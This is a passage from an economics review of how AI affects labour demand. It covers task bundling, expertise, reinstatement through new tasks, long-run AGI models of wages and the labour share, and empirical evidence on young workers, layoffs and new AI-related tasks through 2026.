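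A designer who leaves debugging to people may therefore also have to let them write some of the code. Otherwise debugging becomes slower and less pleasant, and the tool saves less than its makers promised.

### Why jobs bundle tasks

Demirer and colleagues explain that employers don't hire a different specialist for every task because handing work over takes time. They give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cheaper worker could do it, but the professor would have to find someone and explain what to do while the students waited. In their model, a firm's cost for a job is the skill the job requires multiplied by the time it takes, including the time spent handing work to the next person. Splitting a job saves money on skill but adds hand-offs.

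Suppose one task needs a skill of 3 for one hour, another needs a skill of 1 for two hours, and the hand-off between them takes three hours. One person doing both must be paid for both skills throughout, which costs (3 + 1) × (1 + 2), or 12. Two people cost 3 × (1 + 3) + 1 × 2, or 14, because the first also spends three hours on the hand-off, so the firm combines the tasks. Now suppose AI does the first task, leaving an hour of checking that needs a skill of only 1, and shortens the hand-off to two hours. One person would cost 6 and two people 5, so the firm would split the job. With other numbers, AI would lead firms to combine jobs they now keep separate, and Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction.

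Garicano, Li and Wu base their argument in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* on the same cost of separating tasks. They point out that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. If a task is easy to remove from a job, AI can compete for it directly. If removing it is costly, AI is more likely to assist the person who does the whole job. In a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, Garicano names three things that hold a strong bundle together: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that carries over between tasks, and results that an employer can only measure jointly. Where tasks are clean and easy to verify, he expects their price to collapse once AI is good enough, unless demand, regulation or a preference for dealing with humans protects the job.

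By this reasoning, the task model overstates the fall in labour demand for strong bundles and is roughly right about weak ones. But AI can also weaken a bundle. A system that writes a full summary of a case makes it easier for one person to take over from another, and a firm that could not split the job before may now do so.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

When people must do all the remaining tasks in a job, it matters whether AI has taken the easy ones or the difficult ones. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two American occupations that computers changed a great deal. Both did many routine tasks that software could take over. Accounting clerks mostly lost easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and were left with solving problems, whereas inventory clerks lost harder ones, such as computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing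 and stocking.

| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−31%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| Workers multiplied by pay | −5% | +139% |

Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in each occupation. Autor and Thompson attribute this to changes in the supply of qualified workers. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Removing the easy tasks leaves work that fewer people are qualified to do, so pay rises and employment falls. Standard task models would predict similar outcomes for both kinds of clerk, because both lost routine tasks.

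Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured each task's expertise by the words in its description. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and mostly belongs to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Relative pay fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained easy ones. The opposite happened in occupations that lost easy tasks or gained expert ones.

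The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks employed more people and paid them better, while those that lost tasks shrank but did not pay less. The task model and the expertise framework therefore each explain part of these changes. In Autor and Thompson's interpretation, the number of tasks changes how much work an occupation has, and the expertise required changes how many people can do it.

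This is good evidence that it matters which tasks disappear, as well as how many. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause of the changes in employment. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because each clerk got more done and employers needed only so much accounting. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. The growth of warehouses probably also explains some of the rise in the number of inventory clerks. Since all the effects are relative to other occupations, they don't show whether total labour demand rose or fell.

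If hours per worker stayed about the same, the wage bill fell slightly for accounting clerks, whose expertise became more valuable, and more than doubled for inventory clerks, whose expertise became less valuable. The value of expertise and the wage bill also moved in opposite directions for taxi drivers after ride-hailing apps arrived.

So advice to leave a task to the mechanic needs to specify which kind of task. A tool that does the paperwork and leaves mechanics to find faults would tend to raise their pay and restrict who can do the job. A tool that finds the faults and leaves mechanics to turn the screws would tend to lower their pay and open the job to more people. In an example from MIT lecture slides (2026), an occupation loses a quarter of its tasks, and productivity rises whether those tasks are expert or inexpert. If they are expert, employment rises and wages stay flat or fall.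 If they are inexpert, wages rise and employment stays flat or falls.

Employers can also regroup tasks into different jobs after an AI system has been designed. Gans describes a radiologist who interprets images and consults with other physicians, while someone in a separate technical role manages quality and the AI models. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine consulting and oversight of the models in one broad job, or give them to two specialists. Pay could then depend on skills that hardly mattered before.

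Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job whose holder used to do the automated task. For instance, a rule that allowed only qualified lawyers to do AI document review might protect the lawyers' jobs but eliminate paralegals' jobs.

### Redefining the tasks

Economists who use the task model can reasonably reply that nothing in it fixes the size of a task, so steps that belong together can count as one task. Steps 2 to 4 in the chain example become a single task that takes a person 39 minutes by hand and 15.6 with AI, and the firm gives it to AI because that is cheaper. Similarly, writing and debugging code become the single task of "producing working software". When tasks are defined at the right size, the original rule holds again.

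Demirer and colleagues support this defence in part. They show that many firms with fixed sequences of steps can add up to a standard production function for the whole economy:

Y = (θ_A × A^ρ + θ_M × M^ρ + (1 − θ_A − θ_M) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is the labour that checks AI's work, M is labour that works by hand, and K is capital. The two θs are weights, and ρ is negative, so the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is below one. This requires strong assumptions, including that all firms organise work in the same way and differ only in how well they can use AI. Under those assumptions, the macroeconomic model can leave out chains and hand-offs because the weights already include their effects.

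The drawback is that nobody can infer how work is organised from the weights. Demirer and colleagues point out that aggregate data cannot show how steps follow one another. The right list of tasks also varies with the workflow and the technology. The same step can belong to a larger task in one workflow and stand alone in another, and an improvement in AI can merge two tasks that were separate the year before. An economist who redraws the list after seeing what firms automated can make the model fit almost any outcome without having predicted it.

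This is a bigger problem for forecasts about AI than for estimates of past displacement and reinstatement in the United States. Those estimates come from the labour shares of whole industries, so they don't need a list of tasks. Forecasts for AI do, because most of them start with the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the four-step workflow, even if that share is exactly right, AI might do half of the steps or none, depending on their order. In Trammell's example, automating half of the tasks saves no labour, but automating the rest as well saves all of it.

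Assuming that jobs don't change causes a similar problem when researchers estimate AI's effect on pay. Gans finds that the error can be positive or negative, depending on whether firms split jobs or combine them. Researchers have to observe how the jobs changed before they can correct for it.

Better data would restore some of the lost predictive power. Firms often have records of the order in which people carry out the steps of their work, and researchers could add how long each step takes, how often AI fails at it and who checks the result. With those data, Demirer and colleagues' method can find the cheapest arrangement for a given workflow and estimate how it would change with better AI. Few studies have collected such data. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of experiments with AI at work used simple, well-defined tasks, for which separability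 is most likely to hold.

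## New tasks that AI can also do

New tasks raise labour demand only if people do them. Producers give a new task to people if people can do it more cheaply than machines, and labour benefits only while that remains true. With earlier machines, economists could reasonably assume that people would be cheaper for new tasks, but general-purpose AI may be able to do a new task soon after it appears, or even at once.

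### The condition on costs

Acemoglu and Restrepo write the condition in their 2018 paper as:

R > W/γ(N)

R is the rental rate of capital, W is the wage and γ(N) is labour's productivity in the newest task. In this version of the model, machines are equally productive in every task they can do, so R is also the cost of one unit of machine work. If a mechanic earns $40 an hour and completes five units of a new task per hour, each unit costs $8, and the condition holds as long as a unit of machine work costs more than that.

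In the original model, no machine can do the newest task yet. Firms take up that task if a person can do it more cheaply than a machine can do the oldest task in production, which the new task would replace. Once AI can do the newest task too, the same comparison also determines whether a person or AI does it. If AI is better at some tasks than others, the person has to be cheaper than the AI at the new task itself.

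The condition can fail even if people remain good at new tasks. When Acemoglu and Restrepo let savings determine the amount of capital, very patient households save so much that machines become cheap relative to labour. A new task for people would then cost more than the old machine task it replaced, so inventors stop creating new tasks and machines end up doing everything. This outcome is possible if:

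ρ < B − δ − θg

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, B is the output of a unit of capital when machines do every task, and δ is depreciation. The last term is the growth rate, g, times θ, which measures how much households prefer steady consumption. Under full automation, the labour share is zero and the economy grows simply by accumulating machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this Leontief's "horse equilibrium", after his comparison of workers with horses. Because more productive machines raise B, a large enough improvement could move an economy from a balance between people and machines to full automation, "with disastrous consequences for labor".

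Acemoglu and Restrepo thought automation and new tasks were more likely to balance, because people have a comparative advantage in new tasks. Historical evidence supported this view. Keynes predicted in 1930 that machines would cause widespread unemployment, and the economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1965 that they were making human labour redundant. Yet American employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of that to faster growth in occupations with new job titles.

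This advantage was plausible when machines were built for specific tasks. The dedicated machinery of an old assembly line does not work with modern robots, and a first-generation calculator does not work with a computer. To automate a new task, someone had to notice it and then design, build and sell a machine for it, while people only had to learn the task. General-purpose AI removes much of this head start because the same system can attempt a task that appeared last week, if the task needs no new hardware.

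### How long people keep a new task

The length of the head start affects the labour share directly. In the model's long-run balance, automation and new tasks both advance by the same amount each year, called Δ (delta). A new task starts at the top of the line, and the dividing point between people and machines is a distance n below it. Automation therefore reaches the task after n/Δ years. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, the labour share equals n, so:

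Labour share = new tasks per year × years each task stays with people

As an illustration, if new tasks make up 0.02 of production each year and people keep each one for 30 years, the labour share is 0.60. If AI can do each new task after 10 years instead, the share falls to 0.20. Keeping it at 0.60 would then require new tasks to make up 0.06 of production each year.

| New tasks per year | Years with people | Labour share | Years until the task drops out of production |
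|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.60 | 17 |
| 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 | 17 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |

Each new task replaces an old one, so at a rate of 0.06 a year the economy replaces all its tasks within 17 years, and at 0.30 a year within about three (last column). If AI can do each new task immediately, no rate of new tasks is fast enough.

Steering also raises the labour share less when people keep new tasks for less time. A policy that produces 20% more new tasks raises the share by 12 percentage points if people keep them for 30 years, but by only 4 points if they keep them for 10. Helping people into tasks that AI will be slow to learn could therefore raise the labour share as much as creating more tasks. At 0.02 new tasks a year, each extra year that people keep them adds 2 points.

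Measured rates of reinstatement are much lower than any in the table. The postwar estimate of 0.47% of labour demand a year amounts to about 0.003 of production a year when the labour share is 60%. At that rate, people would have to keep each task for about 200 years on average to hold the share steady. They have kept some tasks that long, such as nursing and cleaning. The true rate is probably higher than the estimate, which leaves out new tasks that appear in the same industry and years as automation.

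The equation applies only to the labour share. In the long-run version of the model, where capital adjusts, automating tasks sooner lowers the labour share and employment but raises the wage, as long as people can still do new tasks more cheaply than machines. Those who work could therefore earn more even if the labour share fell from 0.60 to 0.20. The transition could still be very hard. If the time AI takes to learn tasks suddenly fell from 30 years to 10, machines would take over every human task more than 10 years old, which is two-thirds of human work in this example.

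### Evidence on the life of new work

There is little direct evidence on how quickly AI takes over recently created work. Autor and colleagues date the appearance of new job titles, but a title can stay in use long after machines have taken over many of its tasks. They find that 18% of American workers are in jobs that have appeared since 1970. This shows that new kinds of job can last for decades, but not that people still do the same tasks in them.

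The individual cases are suggestive. Besides Amazon's warehouse jobs, which now face automation, Acemoglu and colleagues discuss ride-hailing, which brought in many new drivers. They write that driverless taxis "could mean the end of the road" for these drivers. But driving passengers was an old task, so the case is better evidence of how long an employment boom can last than of how quickly AI learns new work.

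Data science is a better test. The job title dates from 2008, and American statistical agencies first recognised the occupation in 2018. By 2024 it had 246,000 workers with median earnings of $113,000. AI systems can now write the code and run many of the analyses that data scientists do. If firms hand over most of this work by 2030, people will have done it for a little over 20 years. If data scientists move on to harder questions instead, their tasks will change under the same job title.

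New work also becomes easier to learn as it ages. Its extra pay fades as the expertise spreads, and NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* describes a second, independent paper that supports this finding with different data. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that occupations with many new job titles start with highly educated workers, but their workforce becomes less educated over the following decades. As tasks become standardised, they probably become easier for AI as well as for less educated workers, since standardised tasks come with manuals, training courses and records that a system can learn from.

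However, firms can't always automate a task as soon as AI is able to do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites earlier research showing that most of the tasks language models could affect first need additional software or organisational changes. To measure how long people keep new tasks, researchers would need three dates for each task: when people began doing it, when AI could first do it reliably, and when most firms had switched to AI. If AI could do a new task soon after people began doing it, this would matter less to workers if most firms still took a long time to switch.

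### If AI can do every kind of work

What happens if there is no task, old or new, that AI cannot do? Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out the long-run consequences. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. For each kind of work:

Amount of work done = human labour + compute used / α

Here α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. A task with a very high α may stay with people because automating it would waste compute. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

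He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science and delivering goods, expands or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and design, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the rest of the economy.

In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people deliver goods. Their number is limited, while everything that AI produces grows with compute, so deliveries become more and more valuable until it pays to spend compute on them. People may keep making deliveries alongside AI, but they no longer limit output. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes:

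Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute and A is the output from one unit of it. H is the compute needed to replace all workers if each does the work that takes the most compute to replace. Output now depends on the sum of Q and H, and a worker's wage is A multiplied by the compute needed to replace that worker. People doing supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them, because firms would automate the work if they earned more.

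Suppose A is $1, Q is 400 and H is 600. Workers earn $600 of the $1,000 output, so the labour share is 60%. If compute grows tenfold, output rises to $4,600 and workers still earn $600, but their share falls to 13%. After another tenfold increase, it is 1.5%. Everyone still has a job at the same pay, so the wage bill has not fallen, but workers have gained nothing from output growing to about 40 times its original level.

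In Restrepo's model, new tasks cannot stop the labour share from tending to zero as compute grows. The model already includes every kind of valuable task, even those people have yet to take up, so taking one up does not change the long-run result. A new task could raise a worker's pay once, if AI needs more compute to do it than to do the worker's old task. A steering policy might do some good by moving workers into such tasks.

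Wages can also keep growing if AI does science. When part of the compute goes into research, each unit of compute and each hour of labour becomes more productive. In Restrepo's equations, if compute grows by 20% a year and technology by 10%, wages grow by 10% and output by 30%. The labour share still tends to zero, although wages rise much faster than they do today.

How workers reach this end state depends on whether compute or AI's abilities limit automation. If compute is scarce, firms may leave a task to people for years after AI can do it. Workers move out of automated tasks gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and a group of workers takes a sudden pay cut when it loses its last task. Restrepo notes that inequality may rise sharply in this case, because workers whose tasks AI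 cannot yet do earn large temporary premiums.

### Whether workers as a group can lose

Restrepo argues that total wages after AGI cannot be lower than before it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. They would leave the AI economy if they earned less there. Some workers could still lose, because the result is about the sum of all wages.

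The argument requires the zone to have everything else it needs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if workers have to compete with AI for land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. In *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the more important objection that he compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers now benefit from machines that make scarce human labour more valuable, and they could lose that advantage. They add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what they contribute.

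### Whether human tasks run out

A second model, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), shows how large that loss could be. It breaks work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or judging an answer, and ranks them by how much compute they take. Machines can do every task up to a compute threshold that rises over time. New jobs are only new combinations of these tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI.

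If that is right, AI that can do the parts may be able to do the new job as soon as it exists, which is the most direct challenge to reinstatement. The argument is a little overstated, because combining the parts can be difficult and tasks that depend on each other are harder to automate separately. But any advantage people have would then lie in combining the parts, and AI may learn to do that too.

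The outcome in this model depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh suggest that they might, because the brain has limited computing power. They simulate four scenarios, all starting with a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
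| Baseline AGI | Has a maximum | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Has a maximum | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many simple tasks and a long tail of harder ones | Very fast, then slow | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Wages collapse once labour is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. People then work alongside machines in some automated tasks and earn no more than a machine does. With the parameters used in the simulations, this wage is about 64% below its starting level. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays there while output eventually grows by 18% a year, so the labour share tends to zero. The model assumes that everyone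 keeps working, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would refuse a job at that wage.

After the collapse, workers earn the same wage as they would with no automation at all. Restrepo's claim that AGI leaves workers no worse off than before any automation is therefore consistent with wages falling by nearly two-thirds from today's level.

Rising wages during automation are also a poor guide to future wages. In one example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that are hard to substitute for each other, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. A policymaker who looked only at pay could believe, until shortly before the fall, that AI complements workers.

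If human tasks have no maximum complexity, the result depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the same parameters, wages grow fastest when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks a year, because faster automation up to that point makes better use of capital. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero. (The paper says it tends to one, apparently by mistake.) Above 18%, investment permanently falls behind automation and wages collapse.

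A limited supply of land or minerals worsens even the gentlest scenario, business as usual. If such resources earn 10% of income, their scarcity eventually holds back investment, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Automated research would raise wages again, as it does in Restrepo's model. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their results cannot show which would be larger.

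They test a policy of holding automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts to slow automation in year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. By then, redistribution would be a much cheaper way to support workers' incomes.

### Scarce computing power

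The usual reply to these models is that, because of comparative advantage, the owners of compute should leave some work to people as long as compute is limited. Economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin compare this with the idea that a superior being might still gain from trading with ants. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, they suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of that idea.

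Restrepo accepts that compute has better uses than replacing everyone, which is why wages stay above zero. But he points out that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their prices, and AI is like the large country. If the compute needed to do a mechanic's work costs $30 an hour, the mechanic cannot earn more than that, however useful the work is.

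This ceiling depends on how difficult the mechanic's work is for AI compared with other work. If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, the mechanic's work takes half as much compute, but each unit of compute is worth twice as much, so the ceiling stays the same. If AI becomes twice as efficient only at the mechanic's work, the ceiling halves.

Scarce compute can therefore keep people employed, but their wages will stay high only if replacing them remains expensive, and the labour share will stay up only if compute stops growing much faster than the workforce. Based on Restrepo's figures, compute could stay scarce for some time. He cites an estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations per second in 2023, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a single human brain. Eight billion brains could therefore perform at least 8 × 10^25 operations per second, 80,000 times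 as many as the computers. The brain estimates measure what a brain can do rather than what a job requires, and much office work probably needs far less computation.

Thompson and colleagues give reasons why compute might grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but only 4% a year in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can substitute for chips. Between 2014 and 2023, the efficiency gains they brought to language models were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, so slower hardware progress alone would not guarantee that compute stays scarce.

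### Physical work and high costs

People may keep physical tasks for longer than office work. Seeing and moving take a lot of compute, though they feel easy because the brain devotes so much of its capacity to them. Robots also have to be built one at a time, whereas a software update can reach every office at once. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines the work requires, and counts energy as part of compute. These assumptions are reasonable for the very long run, but they leave out the years it takes to build the robots.

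Cost can delay automation even where the technology works. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that human labour would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that the best AI system in August 2025 scored 16% on a test of learning unfamiliar rules, against 62% for the average person. AI has improved a lot since then, so the score is weak evidence of a lasting gap. The cost estimate is more useful, but it covers only computer vision, and a general-purpose system that needs little adaptation for each workplace could become cheaper sooner.

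This argument supports reinstatement only if enough new tasks are physical and pay well. If automation pushed millions of office workers into repair and care work, employment could hold up while wages in those jobs fell, including for the people already doing them.

### Services that people want from people

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay partly to see human effort and achievement. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines can do everything.

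Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so strong. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI system as good as the best therapists were always available and knew them perfectly. Parents of a sick child would probably accept a better diagnosis without "the human touch". Korinek and Suh add that human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and that people may one day be unable to tell a robot from a person.

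This argument depends on how much of their income people spend on human-provided services as they get richer, not just on whether some people will always prefer a human. If 20% of all spending goes to services that only people can provide, and wages are 80% of the cost of those services, they alone keep the labour share at 16% or more. Total pay in these services then grows as fast as the economy. If people instead spend a fixed amount while the economy grows, the labour share tends to zero, as Restrepo predicts. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education as incomes rise. That is encouraging for workers, but it doesn't show that people will want humans to provide these services when AI can do it better.

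### Supervising AI

Acemoglu and colleagues put more weight on AI's unreliability, so they expect AI to advise experts more often than replace them. One of their examples is an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations. Someone with expertise has to check what the AI does, which is itself a new task.

The argument is strong where mistakes are expensive and a person can spot them, but weaker where people are poor judges of AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes field experiments in which consultants could not reliably tell which tasks AI did well, so they trusted it when they shouldn't have. A firm gains little from paying a supervisor who misses the errors, and may instead use a second AI system to check the first.

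Supervising AI can keep up labour demand only if people remain better at it than AI and the hours it takes grow with the amount of work AI does. But more reliable systems need fewer checks. If one person can supervise ten AI agents now and a hundred in a few years, the number of agents has to grow tenfold to keep the same number of supervisors employed.

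## What AI has done to labour demand so far

By late 2026, employers have had four years to use generative AI, so some of the effects predicted by the task model should show up in records of jobs, pay and output. Total employment in the United States shows no clear sign of displacement by AI. The best evidence of displacement is that companies have hired fewer people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. New tasks have appeared, but the people who do them haven't had larger pay rises than similar workers. AI has multiplied the amount of code written, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

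### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take on their tasks, and compare the groups' employment growth since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

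Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22–25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

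The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records exclude bonuses, overtime and shares. Most of the people affected were therefore never hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

This is a big change for young workers but a small one for the economy. Young workers hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If the number of young workers in those groups had also grown by 10%, total employment would be at most 1.2% higher, or about 0.3% a year since late 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would be slightly smaller than the 0.4% a year in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

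AI may not have caused all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and control for other explanations.

| Control | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

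Controlling for education changes the estimate the most, and the change is hard to interpret. If AI mainly replaces the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the control correctly removes an effect that AI did not cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

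Employment in exposed occupations was also diverging from that in other occupations before ChatGPT. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, and AI is a more plausible explanation for that part of the fall.

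The pattern is also weaker in national data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where exposed occupations grew faster than the rest in the survey. So there is good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed office jobs, but much less evidence that this is happening across the whole economy.

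### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reach a more reassuring result. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

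They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut jobs, and the share of their workers who were young did not fall compared with other workplaces.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
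|---|---|---|
| Country and end of data | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation |
| Result for young workers | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace | No difference between adopters and non-adopters |
| Main weakness | Other shocks may have hit the same occupations | Misses effects that adopters and non-adopters share |

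The studies conflict less than these results suggest. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. But the decline occurred at firms both with and without chatbot initiatives, and they calculate that adoption could explain less than a quarter of it.

Suppose junior employment in some occupation falls by 10% both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, while it stays level in other occupations. Comparing occupations shows a 10% fall, but comparing firms shows no effect. Whether AI is responsible depends on why the non-adopters cut back. They may have stopped hiring because they expected to use AI soon or because adopters took their customers, or a weak economy may have reduced hiring at both kinds of firm.

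Humlum and Vestergaard think that effects on non-adopters were small. The 11 occupations consistently accounted for 20% of Denmark's hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. This evidence is fairly convincing for people with jobs, but the survey covered only people already working in these occupations, so it could not include graduates who had not been hired.

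The Danish study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours by the end of 2024, but weak evidence about AI's effects in 2026. The American gap has grown considerably since the Danish data end, and AI agents that complete long tasks on their own spread mostly after that.

### Layoffs and vacancies

The most quoted figure on displacement comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. By comparison, at the 1987–2017 rate of 0.70% a year, automation of all kinds would displace the labour of about 1.1 million workers every year.

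The count could understate or overstate displacement. It misses vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has suggested that some firms also cut staff to pay for AI. In that case workers lose their jobs because of AI, although AI may not be doing their tasks.

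The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. This pattern doesn't look like displacement that grows as AI improves, but a few large announcements can dominate any month.

In June 2026 Goldman also estimated AI's net effect on employment, including hiring that did not happen, as a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, or less than 0.1% of American employment over a year. Rework, a software vendor, reports an earlier Goldman estimate that AI replaced about 25,000 jobs a month and added back about 9,000 by assisting workers. The ratio of jobs added to jobs replaced, 0.36, does not measure how much reinstatement offsets displacement, because the 9,000 jobs come from AI making existing work more productive, whereas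 reinstatement requires new tasks.

Other evidence points to the same narrow group of jobs:

- Companies in the S&P 500 that discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than other companies did. Goldman found no such relationship across the economy, Fortune (2025) reported.
- American call centres employ 39% fewer people than their earlier trend implied, according to Goldman figures in Webull's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*.
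- Demand for writing, translation and other work that AI easily replaces fell by 20–50% on online freelancing platforms, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in their review of earlier studies.
- Census Bureau data show less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries after the release of ChatGPT. *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which summarises this work by L. C. Tucker, adds that some of the trends may have begun earlier.
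- In California, unemployment insurance claims provide suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. This 2026 study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, is an exception to their finding that the change comes from hiring alone.

AI probably affects labour demand first on freelance platforms and in call centres because clients there buy separate tasks, which are easier to automate than whole jobs.

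### New tasks at work

Humlum and Vestergaard provide the most direct evidence of new tasks. About 8% of chatbot users took on new tasks because of AI when their employers did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 17% when employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training. For example, software developers adapt coding assistants to their projects, lawyers write rules for using AI, and marketing staff prompt chatbots for copy and revise the results.

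About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involve producing content or ideas with AI. Checking quality, ethics and compliance makes up 35%, and fitting AI into the workplace 26%. Some of these tasks may not last, because a firm introduces chatbots only once and a better system needs less checking. Others, such as detecting homework written with a chatbot, exist only because AI causes problems. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot still reported extra work because of AI. This extra work takes up teachers' time, but it does not raise the value of what schools produce in the way the model's new tasks do.

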